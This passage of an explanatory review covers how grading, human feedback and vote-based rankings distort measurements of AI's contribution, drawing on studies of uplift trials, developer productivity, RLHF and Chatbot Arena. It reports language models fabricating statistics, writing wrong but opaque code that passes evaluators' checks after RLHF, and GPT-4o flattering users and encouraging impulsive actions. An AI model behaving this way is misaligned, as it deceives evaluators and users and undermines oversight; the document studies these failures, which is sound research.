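Language models can show something similar when they grade work. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) had ChatGPT grade people's photo captions for interest, effort and accuracy. In testing, ChatGPT sometimes gave all three criteria the same score and justification when it graded them together. The researchers then switched to a separate request for each criterion, and they had their human graders score the criteria separately too. Separate scoring may keep a grader from copying one score to the next, but the grader can still judge a caption more accurate because it is lively.

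In the consulting case, the halo effect was unlikely to distort the correctness score, because the grader only had to check which brand the note named. In most professional work, a grader has to judge many claims, often without an answer key, and the quality of the writing can influence each judgement.

### Claims that graders can't check

A grader who reads only the text can't detect some errors. For example, an invented study looks just like a real one until somebody checks whether it exists.

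*A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (Cun, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 129 students in China read two passages on why Chinese children lack critical thinking skills. Both came from drafts of the same student's paper, but the student wrote one and Baidu's chatbot, Wenxin Yiyan, wrote the other. The AI passage had a clear structure but cited research that didn't exist. The student's passage was livelier and used familiar examples, but it was opinionated and weakly argued. The 129 students rated the logical argument of each passage from 1 to 5 without being told which one was AI-written.

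Students who preferred the AI passage praised it for citing studies and giving concrete evidence. Cun and colleagues report that students who rated it at least as highly as the human passage mistook the invented evidence for real research data. They don't say how many students made this mistake. Of the 129 students, 59 rated the AI passage at least as highly, but they may not all have mentioned the evidence.

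The invented research didn't win the AI passage a higher grade overall. The passage averaged about 3.5, compared with about 3.9 for the student's, and 54% of the students rated it lower. Many complained that it lacked evidence, although they don't seem to have noticed that the evidence it did offer was made up. The study compared one pair of passages and used a convenience sample from the researchers' own classes, so it is best read as an example of how fabricated evidence can earn credit, not as an estimate of how often it does.

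Eighty of the students had first heard a 30-minute lecture on logical argument. They rated the human passage lower than the other students did (3.78 compared with 4.20) but gave the AI passage about the same score (3.46 compared with 3.56). The lecture may not explain the difference, because the students who heard it were undergraduates on writing courses and the others were master's students. Knowing about logic wouldn't reveal that a study is invented anyway, since an argument can be valid even when its source is false, and students rating passages in class had little opportunity to search for the study.

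### What rubrics reward

A rubric can give polish more weight than its writers intend. In the consulting case, suggested actions earned top marks only if they fit the chosen strategy, had sound business reasons, and included elaborate detail on how to carry them out. Graders took points off for incomplete explanations. These criteria are reasonable for a consultant's work and cover more than good prose. But GPT-4 could produce a detailed plan for any of the three brands, while a consultant who spent the time on the interviews might have the right brand and a thinner plan.

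Completeness is also easier to grade than correctness. A grader can see at a glance whether a report has a section on risks, but must know the business to judge whether it names the right ones. A grader who is short on time may award the points because the section is there. Writing that section used to take some thought, but AI can now produce it from a single request.

Longer answers have an advantage under such a rubric even if graders try to ignore length. The instructions for the shoe tasks told graders to focus on quality, not length, but graders could follow them and still give a longer answer more points because it covered more of the list.

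### When the style gives AI away

Blind grading only works if graders can't guess who or what wrote each text. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked people without special training to distinguish stories, news articles and recipes written by GPT-3 from those written by humans. The participants did no better than chance. The researchers tried three quick training methods: detailed instructions, annotated examples and pairs of texts to compare. Accuracy rose to 55% at best, and it didn't improve consistently across the three kinds of text. The evaluators' reasons often contradicted one another, and the researchers question how much untrained people's ratings of such fluent text can show.

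The students in the experiment by Cun and colleagues did far better, with about nine in ten correctly picking the AI passage. Their task was easier, because they saw two passages on the same subject side by side and would have been right half the time by guessing. That result also comes from a single pair, which may have been unusually easy to tell apart. People can also fail to spot AI work when nobody has asked them to look for it, as the University of Reading's markers did with nearly all of the GPT-4 exam scripts. Whether blinding works therefore has to be checked for each set of texts and graders.

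A grader who recognises AI writing may mark it down. Almog and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott, in which people evaluating applications to a non-governmental organisation penalised cover letters that seemed to be written with ChatGPT's help, without being told to. When graders can tell which work used AI, their grades can therefore hide real improvements as well as errors. A grader who admires AI might instead mark the work too generously.

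Cun and colleagues argue that this happened with their passages, and that readers' existing opinions of AI's logic shaped their ratings. Their evidence is weak. In a second study, 233 students rated the passages and answered questions about AI writing. The paper reports that opinions of AI's logic predicted which passage people preferred. But in its table of averages, the students who preferred the AI passage thought less of AI's logic than those who preferred the human one (3.46 compared with 3.76 on a six-point scale). Either the table's labels are reversed or the relationship is the opposite of the one claimed. The students might also have based their opinion of AI on the passage they had just read.

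### When polish stops being a sign of care

Graders have a good reason to pay attention to polish, which used to be a quick though imperfect way to judge whether a report was correct. A report with no typing errors, a clear structure and a full set of references took time to write, and someone who took that time had probably also checked the figures.

Suppose half of the reports a manager receives are polished and half are rough, and that 80% of the polished ones and 40% of the rough ones are correct, so 60% are correct overall. Then everyone starts using AI to tidy up the writing, and nothing else changes. Now all of the reports look polished, but 60% are still correct. A manager who still expects 80% of polished reports to be correct will overestimate their accuracy by 20 percentage points. The manager's habit of trusting polished reports was sound until the writers changed how they work.

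In the captioning experiment, captions that people typed themselves took nearly three times as long as captions containing pasted text. Human graders gave the pasted ones higher grades, even though "effortful" was one of the three criteria. Almog and colleagues use pasting as their main sign of outside help, though it doesn't prove that someone used AI. The pasted captions may also have been better descriptions. The grades show that graders couldn't see, or didn't mind, how little work the writer had done.

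The consultants' notes show a similar pattern. The groups with GPT-4 finished 7 to 12 minutes sooner than the group without it and got higher coherence scores. But those scores were not reliable evidence of careful analysis, because the wrong notes lacked a careful reading of the interviews.

### How the grader changes the result

Two graders can disagree about whether AI improved the same work, or by how much. In the shoe tasks, Dell'Acqua and colleagues had both humans and GPT-4 grade the answers. Answers written without AI averaged 4.4 out of 10 from the humans and 7.1 from GPT-4. AI assistance raised the grades by similar amounts, about 1.3 to 1.5 points from the humans and 1.2 to 1.3 from GPT-4. But the percentage improvement was 30% to 34% in the human grades and only 17% to 19% in GPT-4's, because GPT-4's grades started higher.

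Answers written with AI had fewer spelling and grammar mistakes, but when the researchers adjusted for this, the gain in human grades hardly changed. Other surface features, such as structure and tone, could still explain some of the gain. The shoe tasks had no right answer that could show how much of it was deserved.

In the captioning experiment, the choice of grader reversed the result. In November 2024, Almog and colleagues paid 208 people to write captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 photographs, with a $1 bonus for each caption that ranked in the top 30%. They told about half the participants that a person would grade the captions and the rest that ChatGPT would. Three graduate students and GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, then graded all the captions out of 9.

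| | Writer expected a human grader | Writer expected ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Average time | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Average grade from ChatGPT | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Average grade from humans | 4.97 | 5.07 |

ChatGPT gave higher grades to captions people wrote when they expected a human grader, while the human graders, three graduate students, gave slightly higher grades to those written when people expected ChatGPT. Both differences were statistically significant, but the second came from only two of the three students.

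Length explains much of the disagreement. An extra 100 characters raised a caption's grade by about 1 point with the human graders and by about half a point with ChatGPT. People who expected ChatGPT to grade them wrote 22 characters more on average, which added about 0.22 points to their grades from the humans, more than their whole lead of 0.10. For captions of the same length, both the humans and ChatGPT gave higher grades to people who expected a human grader.

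Human graders favored pasted captions, and people who expected ChatGPT to grade their work pasted twice as often as those who expected a human grader. When the researchers looked at pasted and typed captions separately, the human grades no longer differed clearly between these two groups of people. ChatGPT still gave higher grades to those who expected a human.

The human grades support three different conclusions. The group that expected ChatGPT did slightly better on the captions as submitted, about the same after accounting for pasting, and worse at a given length. All three calculations are correct, but they answer different questions. An employer who wants the best set of captions should use the unadjusted grades if the extra length describes more of the photograph. If the extra length is padding, the comparison at equal length is fairer. Almog and colleagues think that longer captions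 often show more effort and include more detail. If so, adjusting for length takes away some credit that the writers earned. To find out, someone would have to count the details in each caption that correctly describe the photograph.

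## How does grading distort trials of what AI adds to human work?

Randomly assigning people to work with or without AI makes the two groups comparable, but grading can still distort the comparison because AI changes how work looks as well as how good it is, and graders respond to both. In several studies, AI's benefits looked smaller when researchers measured what people finished instead of what they wrote or believed.

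### What random assignment can't fix

An uplift trial compares people working with AI and people working without it. Researchers divide participants into two groups at random, give both groups the same tasks and measure an outcome, such as a grade or the time taken. The uplift is

average outcome with AI − average outcome without AI

Random assignment leaves only chance differences in skill and motivation between the groups, so a large enough difference in the outcome must come from having AI available. But if the outcome is a grade, AI can change both the correctness and the polish of the work, and randomization can't show how much of a gain came from each. Recruiting more people only makes the estimate of the combined effect more precise. Blind grading doesn't help much either, because graders still see the polish in the text.

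Suppose AI adds half a point to the average grade by making work more correct and another half by making it more polished. The measured uplift is 1 point, twice the gain from correctness alone. If the graders also recognise AI's style in half of the assisted work and take 2 points off each of those pieces, the measured uplift falls to zero, although the work is still more correct.

The grading scale can also hide a benefit. If half of the unassisted reports deserve 8 out of 10, half deserve 10, and AI makes every report 2 points better, the average rises only from 9 to 10 because the scale stops at 10. The same can happen at the bottom of a scale. If a task is so hard that almost nobody finishes it, AI could help people get much further without changing how many finish.

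### Biology on paper

AI developers use uplift trials to find out whether chatbots could help people misuse biology. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 PhD biologists and 50 students. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Everyone wrote answers to five research tasks.

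Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm, wrote a detailed rubric for each task. One expert scored the answers, a second confirmed the scores, and a language model checked them again. The human graders were not told which participants had GPT-4.

| Average gain with GPT-4, on a 10-point scale | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons, though it noted in a footnote that the gain in overall accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only one tested. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

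The completeness scores measured whether an answer included all the necessary details, and people with GPT-4 tended to write longer answers. OpenAI points out that a language model tends to produce long answers, while people using the internet don't always write down every relevant detail they find. The gain in completeness may partly reflect how much people wrote down. The accuracy scores were less vulnerable to this problem, because an answer that missed an early step earned no points for the later steps that depended on it.

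The larger gains among experts are also hard to interpret. The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered risky questions directly, while the students used the standard version, which sometimes refused. The research version also wrote longer lists (18 items compared with 10 in one example), which could have raised completeness scores.

With 100 participants, the trial could detect only very large effects. Very few people scored 9 or 10 on four of the five tasks, so the cap on scores probably hid little benefit on those four tasks. But OpenAI couldn't say how many extra points would mean a real increase in danger. The tasks also tested whether people could find information, not whether they could use it.

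### Biology in the laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured what 153 people with little lab experience, mostly undergraduates, could do in a laboratory. For eight weeks in summer 2025, about half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

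Participants attempted five laboratory tasks, and the main outcome was whether they completed a core sequence of three. The researchers judged success mostly with instruments, so a well-written account couldn't make a failed experiment count as a success. Couriers collected the samples and mixed those from both groups, so the staff who tested them didn't know which participants had AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. Because so few people finished, the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by about three quarters to more than doubling it, so it is not good evidence that AI made no difference.

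Other results hint at a modest benefit. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, though these steps build on one another and so aren't independent pieces of evidence. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

The trial also shows how much the choice of outcome matters. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people without it, but the two groups requested the correct materials about equally often. Measuring only how quickly people started would have shown a clear benefit from AI.

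It is tempting to conclude from these two trials that AI helps with biology on paper but not in the laboratory. But they differed in almost everything else too:

| | OpenAI | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | PhD biologists and students | Novices |
| AI | GPT-4 | Leading models of mid-2025 |
| Time allowed | One session of up to five hours | 39 sessions of four hours |
| Outcome | Average points for written answers | Share of people who completed laboratory work |

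A gain of 0.88 points can't be converted into a percentage of people who finish, and neither trial found a statistically significant difference in its main comparison. To find out how misleading written grades are, researchers would have to evaluate the same work twice, once on paper and once after someone had carried it out.

### Research ideas before and after testing

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) of Stanford University did this with ideas for research on language models. They had 49 researchers write proposals and generated others with a system based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Another language model then rewrote all the proposals in the same style. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the rewritten AI ideas from the human ones were right only half the time.

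Expert reviewers who didn't know the source of each idea rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the human ideas (5.64 versus 4.84 out of 10). But when the researchers split the reviewers into two halves, the halves agreed on which ideas were strong and which were weak only 56% of the time, where chance is 50%. Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with how exciting they found an idea (0.85) and very weakly with how feasible they thought it was (0.10).

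The second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), recruited 43 researchers to carry out these ideas. Each chose a topic, received a human or AI idea at random, and spent about 100 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. New reviewers then scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
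|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost between 1.0 and 2.0 points, falling significantly further than the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas lost points only on the overall score. The AI ideas ended up below the human ideas on all four measures, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance.

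Polished prose is unlikely to explain the early lead, because the proposals had all been rewritten in one style. The AI proposals were still longer, averaging 1,186 words compared with 902. Probably more important, reviewers of a proposal have to imagine the results. One wrote of an AI idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Reviewers of the finished papers could see whether the method worked, and also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs.

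Some AI proposals promised more than anyone was likely to deliver. Six included plans for people to evaluate the results, but the researchers who carried out those projects used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Leaving out those six projects didn't change the main result.

The second study's final outcome was still a reviewer's score, but the reviewers had much better evidence. The people who carried out AI ideas spent less time on them (94 hours on average, compared with 113), but reviewers rated their code about as highly and thought they had followed the original ideas about as closely.

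### What developers believe and what the clock shows

Software developers can compare work with and without AI by how long it takes, which avoids grades altogether. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks on software projects they already knew well, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The measure was

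change in time = (average time with AI ÷ average time without AI) − 1

Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut task time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed AI had cut it by 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, adjusted for difficulty (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

The recorded times were also self-reported, but developers logged them task by task, and the researchers had screen recordings to check them against. To estimate AI's overall effect, developers had to imagine how long the same tasks would have taken without it. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may have made it feel faster.

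Becker and colleagues defined the tasks before assigning which ones allowed AI, because common measures such as lines of code or number of changes can rise without any gain in productivity. AI can write longer code that does the same job, or a developer can split one change into several. When developers in this trial could use AI, they wrote 47% more lines of code relative to the expected size of the task, even though AI slowed them down. Counting lines would have made AI look like a large benefit.

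The result applies to experienced developers, large projects and the tools of early 2025. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that developers from the first trial took 18% less time on tasks with AI (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), while new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these estimates unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore probably missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was busy, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without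 AI.

METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but says the data are only very weak evidence of how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses the results using assumptions chosen to favour a large benefit, and estimates a speedup of about 20%. Measuring time prevents polish from influencing the result, but it doesn't correct for the people and tasks missing from the experiment.

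### Writing code and releasing software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting three generations of tools, from those that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

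| What the researchers counted | Amount compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

The same tools look transformative or modestly useful depending on which row you treat as the outcome. Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to human bottlenecks, since people still have to review the code and decide what to release. They also found more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in the total use of new apps in the apps' first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have discovered them yet.

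Developers chose when to adopt AI rather than being randomly assigned to it, and they may have done so just as they were starting a busy period, although the researchers matched them on earlier activity and ran several checks for this problem. The study also doesn't measure software quality directly. AI might add features to a release or reduce its faults, and a count of releases would miss the improvement.

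### What better outcomes cost

Grades and surveys remain common partly because the alternatives are expensive. In the first study of research ideas, each review of a proposal cost $25. In the second, carrying out one idea cost about $2,660 in pay and bonuses, not counting computing or the $50 paid for each review of the finished paper. METR's first developer trial took nearly 500 hours of work at $150 an hour, or about $74,000. Participants in the laboratory trial attended for about 22,600 hours in total, and only nine completed the core sequence.

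In a report on its own survey of AI use, METR (2026) says surveys are cheap, but people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. It says data from ordinary use is plentiful and fairly cheap, but prone to selection effects.

| Outcome | What can distort it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Overall grade for written work | Polish, length, suspicion of AI and the limits of the scale | Graders' time |
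| Points on a detailed rubric | How much people write down | Experts to write and apply the rubric |
| People's own estimates of AI's benefit | Expectations and how easy the work felt | Very little |
| Amount of code produced | Longer code and smaller changes | Little, if records already exist |
| Time taken on tasks fixed in advance | Missing people and tasks, overlapping work and differences in quality | Skilled workers' pay |
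| Review of a completed project | Reviewers' tastes | Weeks of expert work per project |
| Laboratory results measured by instruments | Too few people finishing | About 150 hours per participant, plus a laboratory |

Polished writing distorts laboratory results measured by instruments the least, followed by the time taken on tasks fixed in advance. Neither measure is a safe choice if the task is too hard or people won't work without AI. Researchers can get more information from an expensive trial by also recording objective intermediate steps, as Hong and colleagues did. Their data on those steps showed progress that wasn't reflected in the completion rate, but such data can't show whether the people who got further would eventually have finished.

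## What happens when models are trained and ranked on human judgements?

Training a model on human judgements makes it produce more answers that people approve of, whether or not the answers are right. In an experiment with two small models, this training raised people's approval of the answers but hardly changed how often they were correct, and people accepted many more of the wrong ones. Rankings based on people's votes have a related weakness, because voters tend to favour models that write longer answers.

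### How a slight preference becomes a habit

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model to people's judgements. The language model then writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. People don't judge these new answers, because that would cost too much.

A reward model usually converts the gap between two scores into a probability:

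chance that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose people compare answers that are equally correct, and choose the one containing a statistic 60% of the time. The reward model will then give a statistic about 0.4 points. Developers usually also penalise the language model for moving far from its starting point. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best-scoring result of training is

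new odds of a statistic = old odds × e^(0.4 ÷ β)

If 10% of answers contained a statistic before training and β is 0.1, training on people's mild preference for statistics raises that share to about 86%. The calculation is the same whether the statistics are real or invented.

Judges reward correct answers when they can recognise them, but a model that can't work out the right answer can still raise its score by adding a statistic. Companies try to prevent this by combining several reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers among these signals.

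### More convincing but no more accurate

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people could judge a model's answers before and after the model received this kind of training. They used two tasks with gold labels. In QuALITY, a reading task, the model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In APPS, a programming task, it wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test for that problem (34 on average).

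For the reading task, the researchers trained the model separately with two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. They had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. In a pilot study, evaluators had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

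The evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether each answer came from the model before or after RLHF. For the reading task, 35 people had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| | Reading, judgements of arguments | Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | Programming, two simple tests |
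|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators passed | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three versions. The last row shows the evaluators' false positive rate, which rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY and 18.3 on APPS (written as "24.1%" and "18.3%" in the abstract). In relative terms, evaluators accepted 59% more of the wrong reading answers and 62% more of the wrong programs.

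The researchers calculated this rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't be due to the model failing different questions. The evaluators didn't put in less effort either, since they used the full three minutes on the reading questions both times and spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds versus 540). In one version of the reading task, their verdicts became less accurate than a coin toss.

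Wen and colleagues also trained the models on the gold labels. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less. This is good evidence that the main problem was the imperfect reward, not reinforcement learning itself.

### What changed in the outputs

Before RLHF, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers often had obvious flaws. One began by defending one option and ended up supporting the other. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent, and their reasoning errors were harder to spot. Both versions of the model made up evidence, but evaluators found the trained model's evidence more convincing. In an answer about open-access journals, the trained model gave economic figures that Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated. The evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

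After training, the model's programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow a program had to rely on testing it, and the trained model's wrong programs often passed their tests. One passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem was also wrong, passing 58.3% of the full set, but it was clearly laid out, so the error was easy to find.

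None of this requires an intention to deceive. Training reinforced whatever earned a reward and did not penalise errors that the reward missed. This may also make the problem hard to detect from the model's internal activity. Wen and colleagues tried a method that looks for signs of bad behaviour there. It detected bad programs almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on the model trained with RLHF.

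### How far the result carries

Both models had only about 7 billion parameters, and the reading model had learned to argue from only 531 examples before RLHF. Some of the increase in false positives may therefore come from clumsy writing becoming competent. Any training that removed the contradictions would have made wrong answers harder to spot. A current model already writes well before RLHF, so RLHF might increase its false positives less, although evaluators might already be accepting more of its wrong answers.

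The time limits matter too, because an evaluator with an hour could have checked each quotation against the passage. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the limits, so their results don't show how much a longer limit would have helped. But the people whose votes developers use often spend less time than these evaluators did (the paper gives one minute as an example).

The programming result is also less surprising than it sounds, because the researchers rewarded programs for passing simple tests and then had people judge them largely with simple tests. Still, the reward was a realistic stand-in for human judgement. It correlated with evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as two evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

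It is also unclear whether the model in the reading task saw the passage. The paper's list of training data gives only the question and answer options as the model's input. If the model never saw the passage, it had little chance of becoming more accurate, and inventing evidence was an easy way to raise its score. However, the paper also reports that the model quoted selectively from the passage, which would be difficult without seeing it.

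The experiment shows that RLHF can make errors harder to catch when judges have little time and the model can't easily improve its answers. It doesn't establish how large the effect is in current commercial models, which developers also train on tasks with automatically checkable answers.

### Do people reward agreement?

Sycophancy is another way to win approval without being right. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for signs of it in human preferences that Anthropic had collected for training. They described each pair of answers using 23 features and estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Other things being equal, people tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs.

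Together, the 23 features correctly predicted 71.3% of people's choices on new data, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. That accuracy makes the analysis credible, but it doesn't show how much agreement mattered by itself.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) analyzes three preference datasets, including Anthropic's and Chatbot Arena's, and takes into account that agreeing with a user is appropriate when the user is right. The answers people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between datasets. The largest differences often came from cases where agreement was appropriate. People therefore seem to prefer unwarranted agreement in some situations but not others.

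*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) casts more doubt on human preferences as the main cause of sycophancy. It measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in three families of open models. Most of it was present before preference training began, when the models had only learned to predict text and then to imitate example answers. On most tests, preference training added little or nothing. The four most sycophantic datasets all consisted of example answers, which also made up far more of the training data than preferences did. The paper concludes that sycophancy may be due more to developers' choice of training data than to human preferences.

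Human judgements could still have an indirect effect. OpenAI says existing models write some of its example answers, and those models may have become sycophantic through earlier preference training. Open training recipes may also differ from those of a company that can train on feedback from its own users.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI used such feedback in an update to GPT-4o released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version the next day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, OpenAI reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

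The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said that such ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so it's unclear from the incident how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. The standing instructions mattered too, since changing them reduced much of the problem before OpenAI restored the old model.

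In tests before release, a small group of users had seemed to like the new model, which is unsurprising if its training had rewarded answers that users like. A test based on users' approval can't reveal that a model has become too eager to please. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because of the positive results from users.

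Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning for the company to release a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones it intended. OpenAI's published model guidelines already had a section on avoiding sycophancy.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks and might let volunteers try some updates first. It also promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if user tests went well. This last promise addresses the mistake most directly, because it lets the testers' judgement outweigh users' approval. OpenAI made these commitments within days of the incident, so they don't show whether the new process works.

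### Ranking models by votes

Human votes also decide which models appear best. On Chatbot Arena, which LMArena runs, users enter any prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site estimates each model's strength with the Bradley-Terry formula, which reward models also use. The larger the difference in strength, the more often the stronger model should win.

The votes don't show why people preferred an answer. To separate style from the rest, statisticians can add a term to the formula:

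chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(difference in ability + γ × difference in style))

Here γ measures how much style affects votes. If the models have equal ability, γ is 0.25, and A's style score is 1 unit higher, then A wins about 56% of the time. That advantage equals about 43 points on the Elo scale, which rankings of AI models borrow from chess. "Ability" in this formula means whatever else makes people vote for a model, which may include giving correct answers.

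LMSYS (2024), the research group behind the site, introduced this adjustment as "style control" in August 2024. As Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, it covers an answer's length and its use of headings, bold text and lists. They measure the difference in length as a share of the two answers' combined length, so a difference of 20 tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word) counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

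Adjusting for style changed the rankings. The smaller models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place. Length had the largest effect of the style features, and formatting mattered much less.

These results show that style and votes are related, but not how much of the relationship is undeserved. As with the photo captions, adjusting for length can remove credit that longer work deserves, for example when the extra length is correct working on a maths problem. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge this problem and say that randomised experiments would help.

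The adjustment can also miss features that nobody has measured. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added the number of emojis and how positive or negative an answer sounds. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a similar ranking that adjusts for length, formatting and how long answers take to load. None of these adjustments accounts for whether the answers are correct. If voters favor an answer because they believe a false claim in it, the adjusted ranking still counts their votes as evidence of the model's ability.

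Developers can also test several unreleased models on the site. Critics argue that this inflates scores, because the version that scores best will have been partly lucky. Arena replied that it estimated the advantage at about 11 Elo points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it disappears as new votes come in. New votes will remove the effect of luck, but if a developer picks the version with the most charming tone, people who like that tone will keep voting for it.

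### Expert comparisons on professional work

Chatbot Arena's voters may know little about the subject and can vote after a quick look. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used much better-qualified judges. This OpenAI benchmark contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The tasks call for work such as legal documents, spreadsheets and presentations. For a subset of 220 tasks, experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. Grading a task for the first time took them 109 minutes on average, while a professional would need about 404 minutes to do the task.

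The blinding was imperfect. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best. Graders judged its work as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. It was particularly strong on appearance, including formatting and slide layout. GPT-5 ranked lower overall but was particularly strong on accuracy, including calculations and following instructions. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude's win rate was 48% for PowerPoint files but 14% for plain text, where GPT-5 reached 22%. But different occupations produce different kinds of file, so layout may not explain the whole gap.

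The researchers also sorted the graders' written reasons for their choices. The most common reason Claude, Gemini and Grok lost was that they didn't fully follow instructions. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting, and a prompt that told it to check its layout and its work more carefully raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. Graders can reasonably penalize poor formatting, since a client has good reason to reject a slide with the text cut off. But it means that a model's win rate can rise without its facts or calculations improving.

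### How much the graders agreed

Two graders agreed 71% of the time on average, but this figure needs some explanation. The researchers gave each verdict a score of 1 if the model won, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it lost, then calculated

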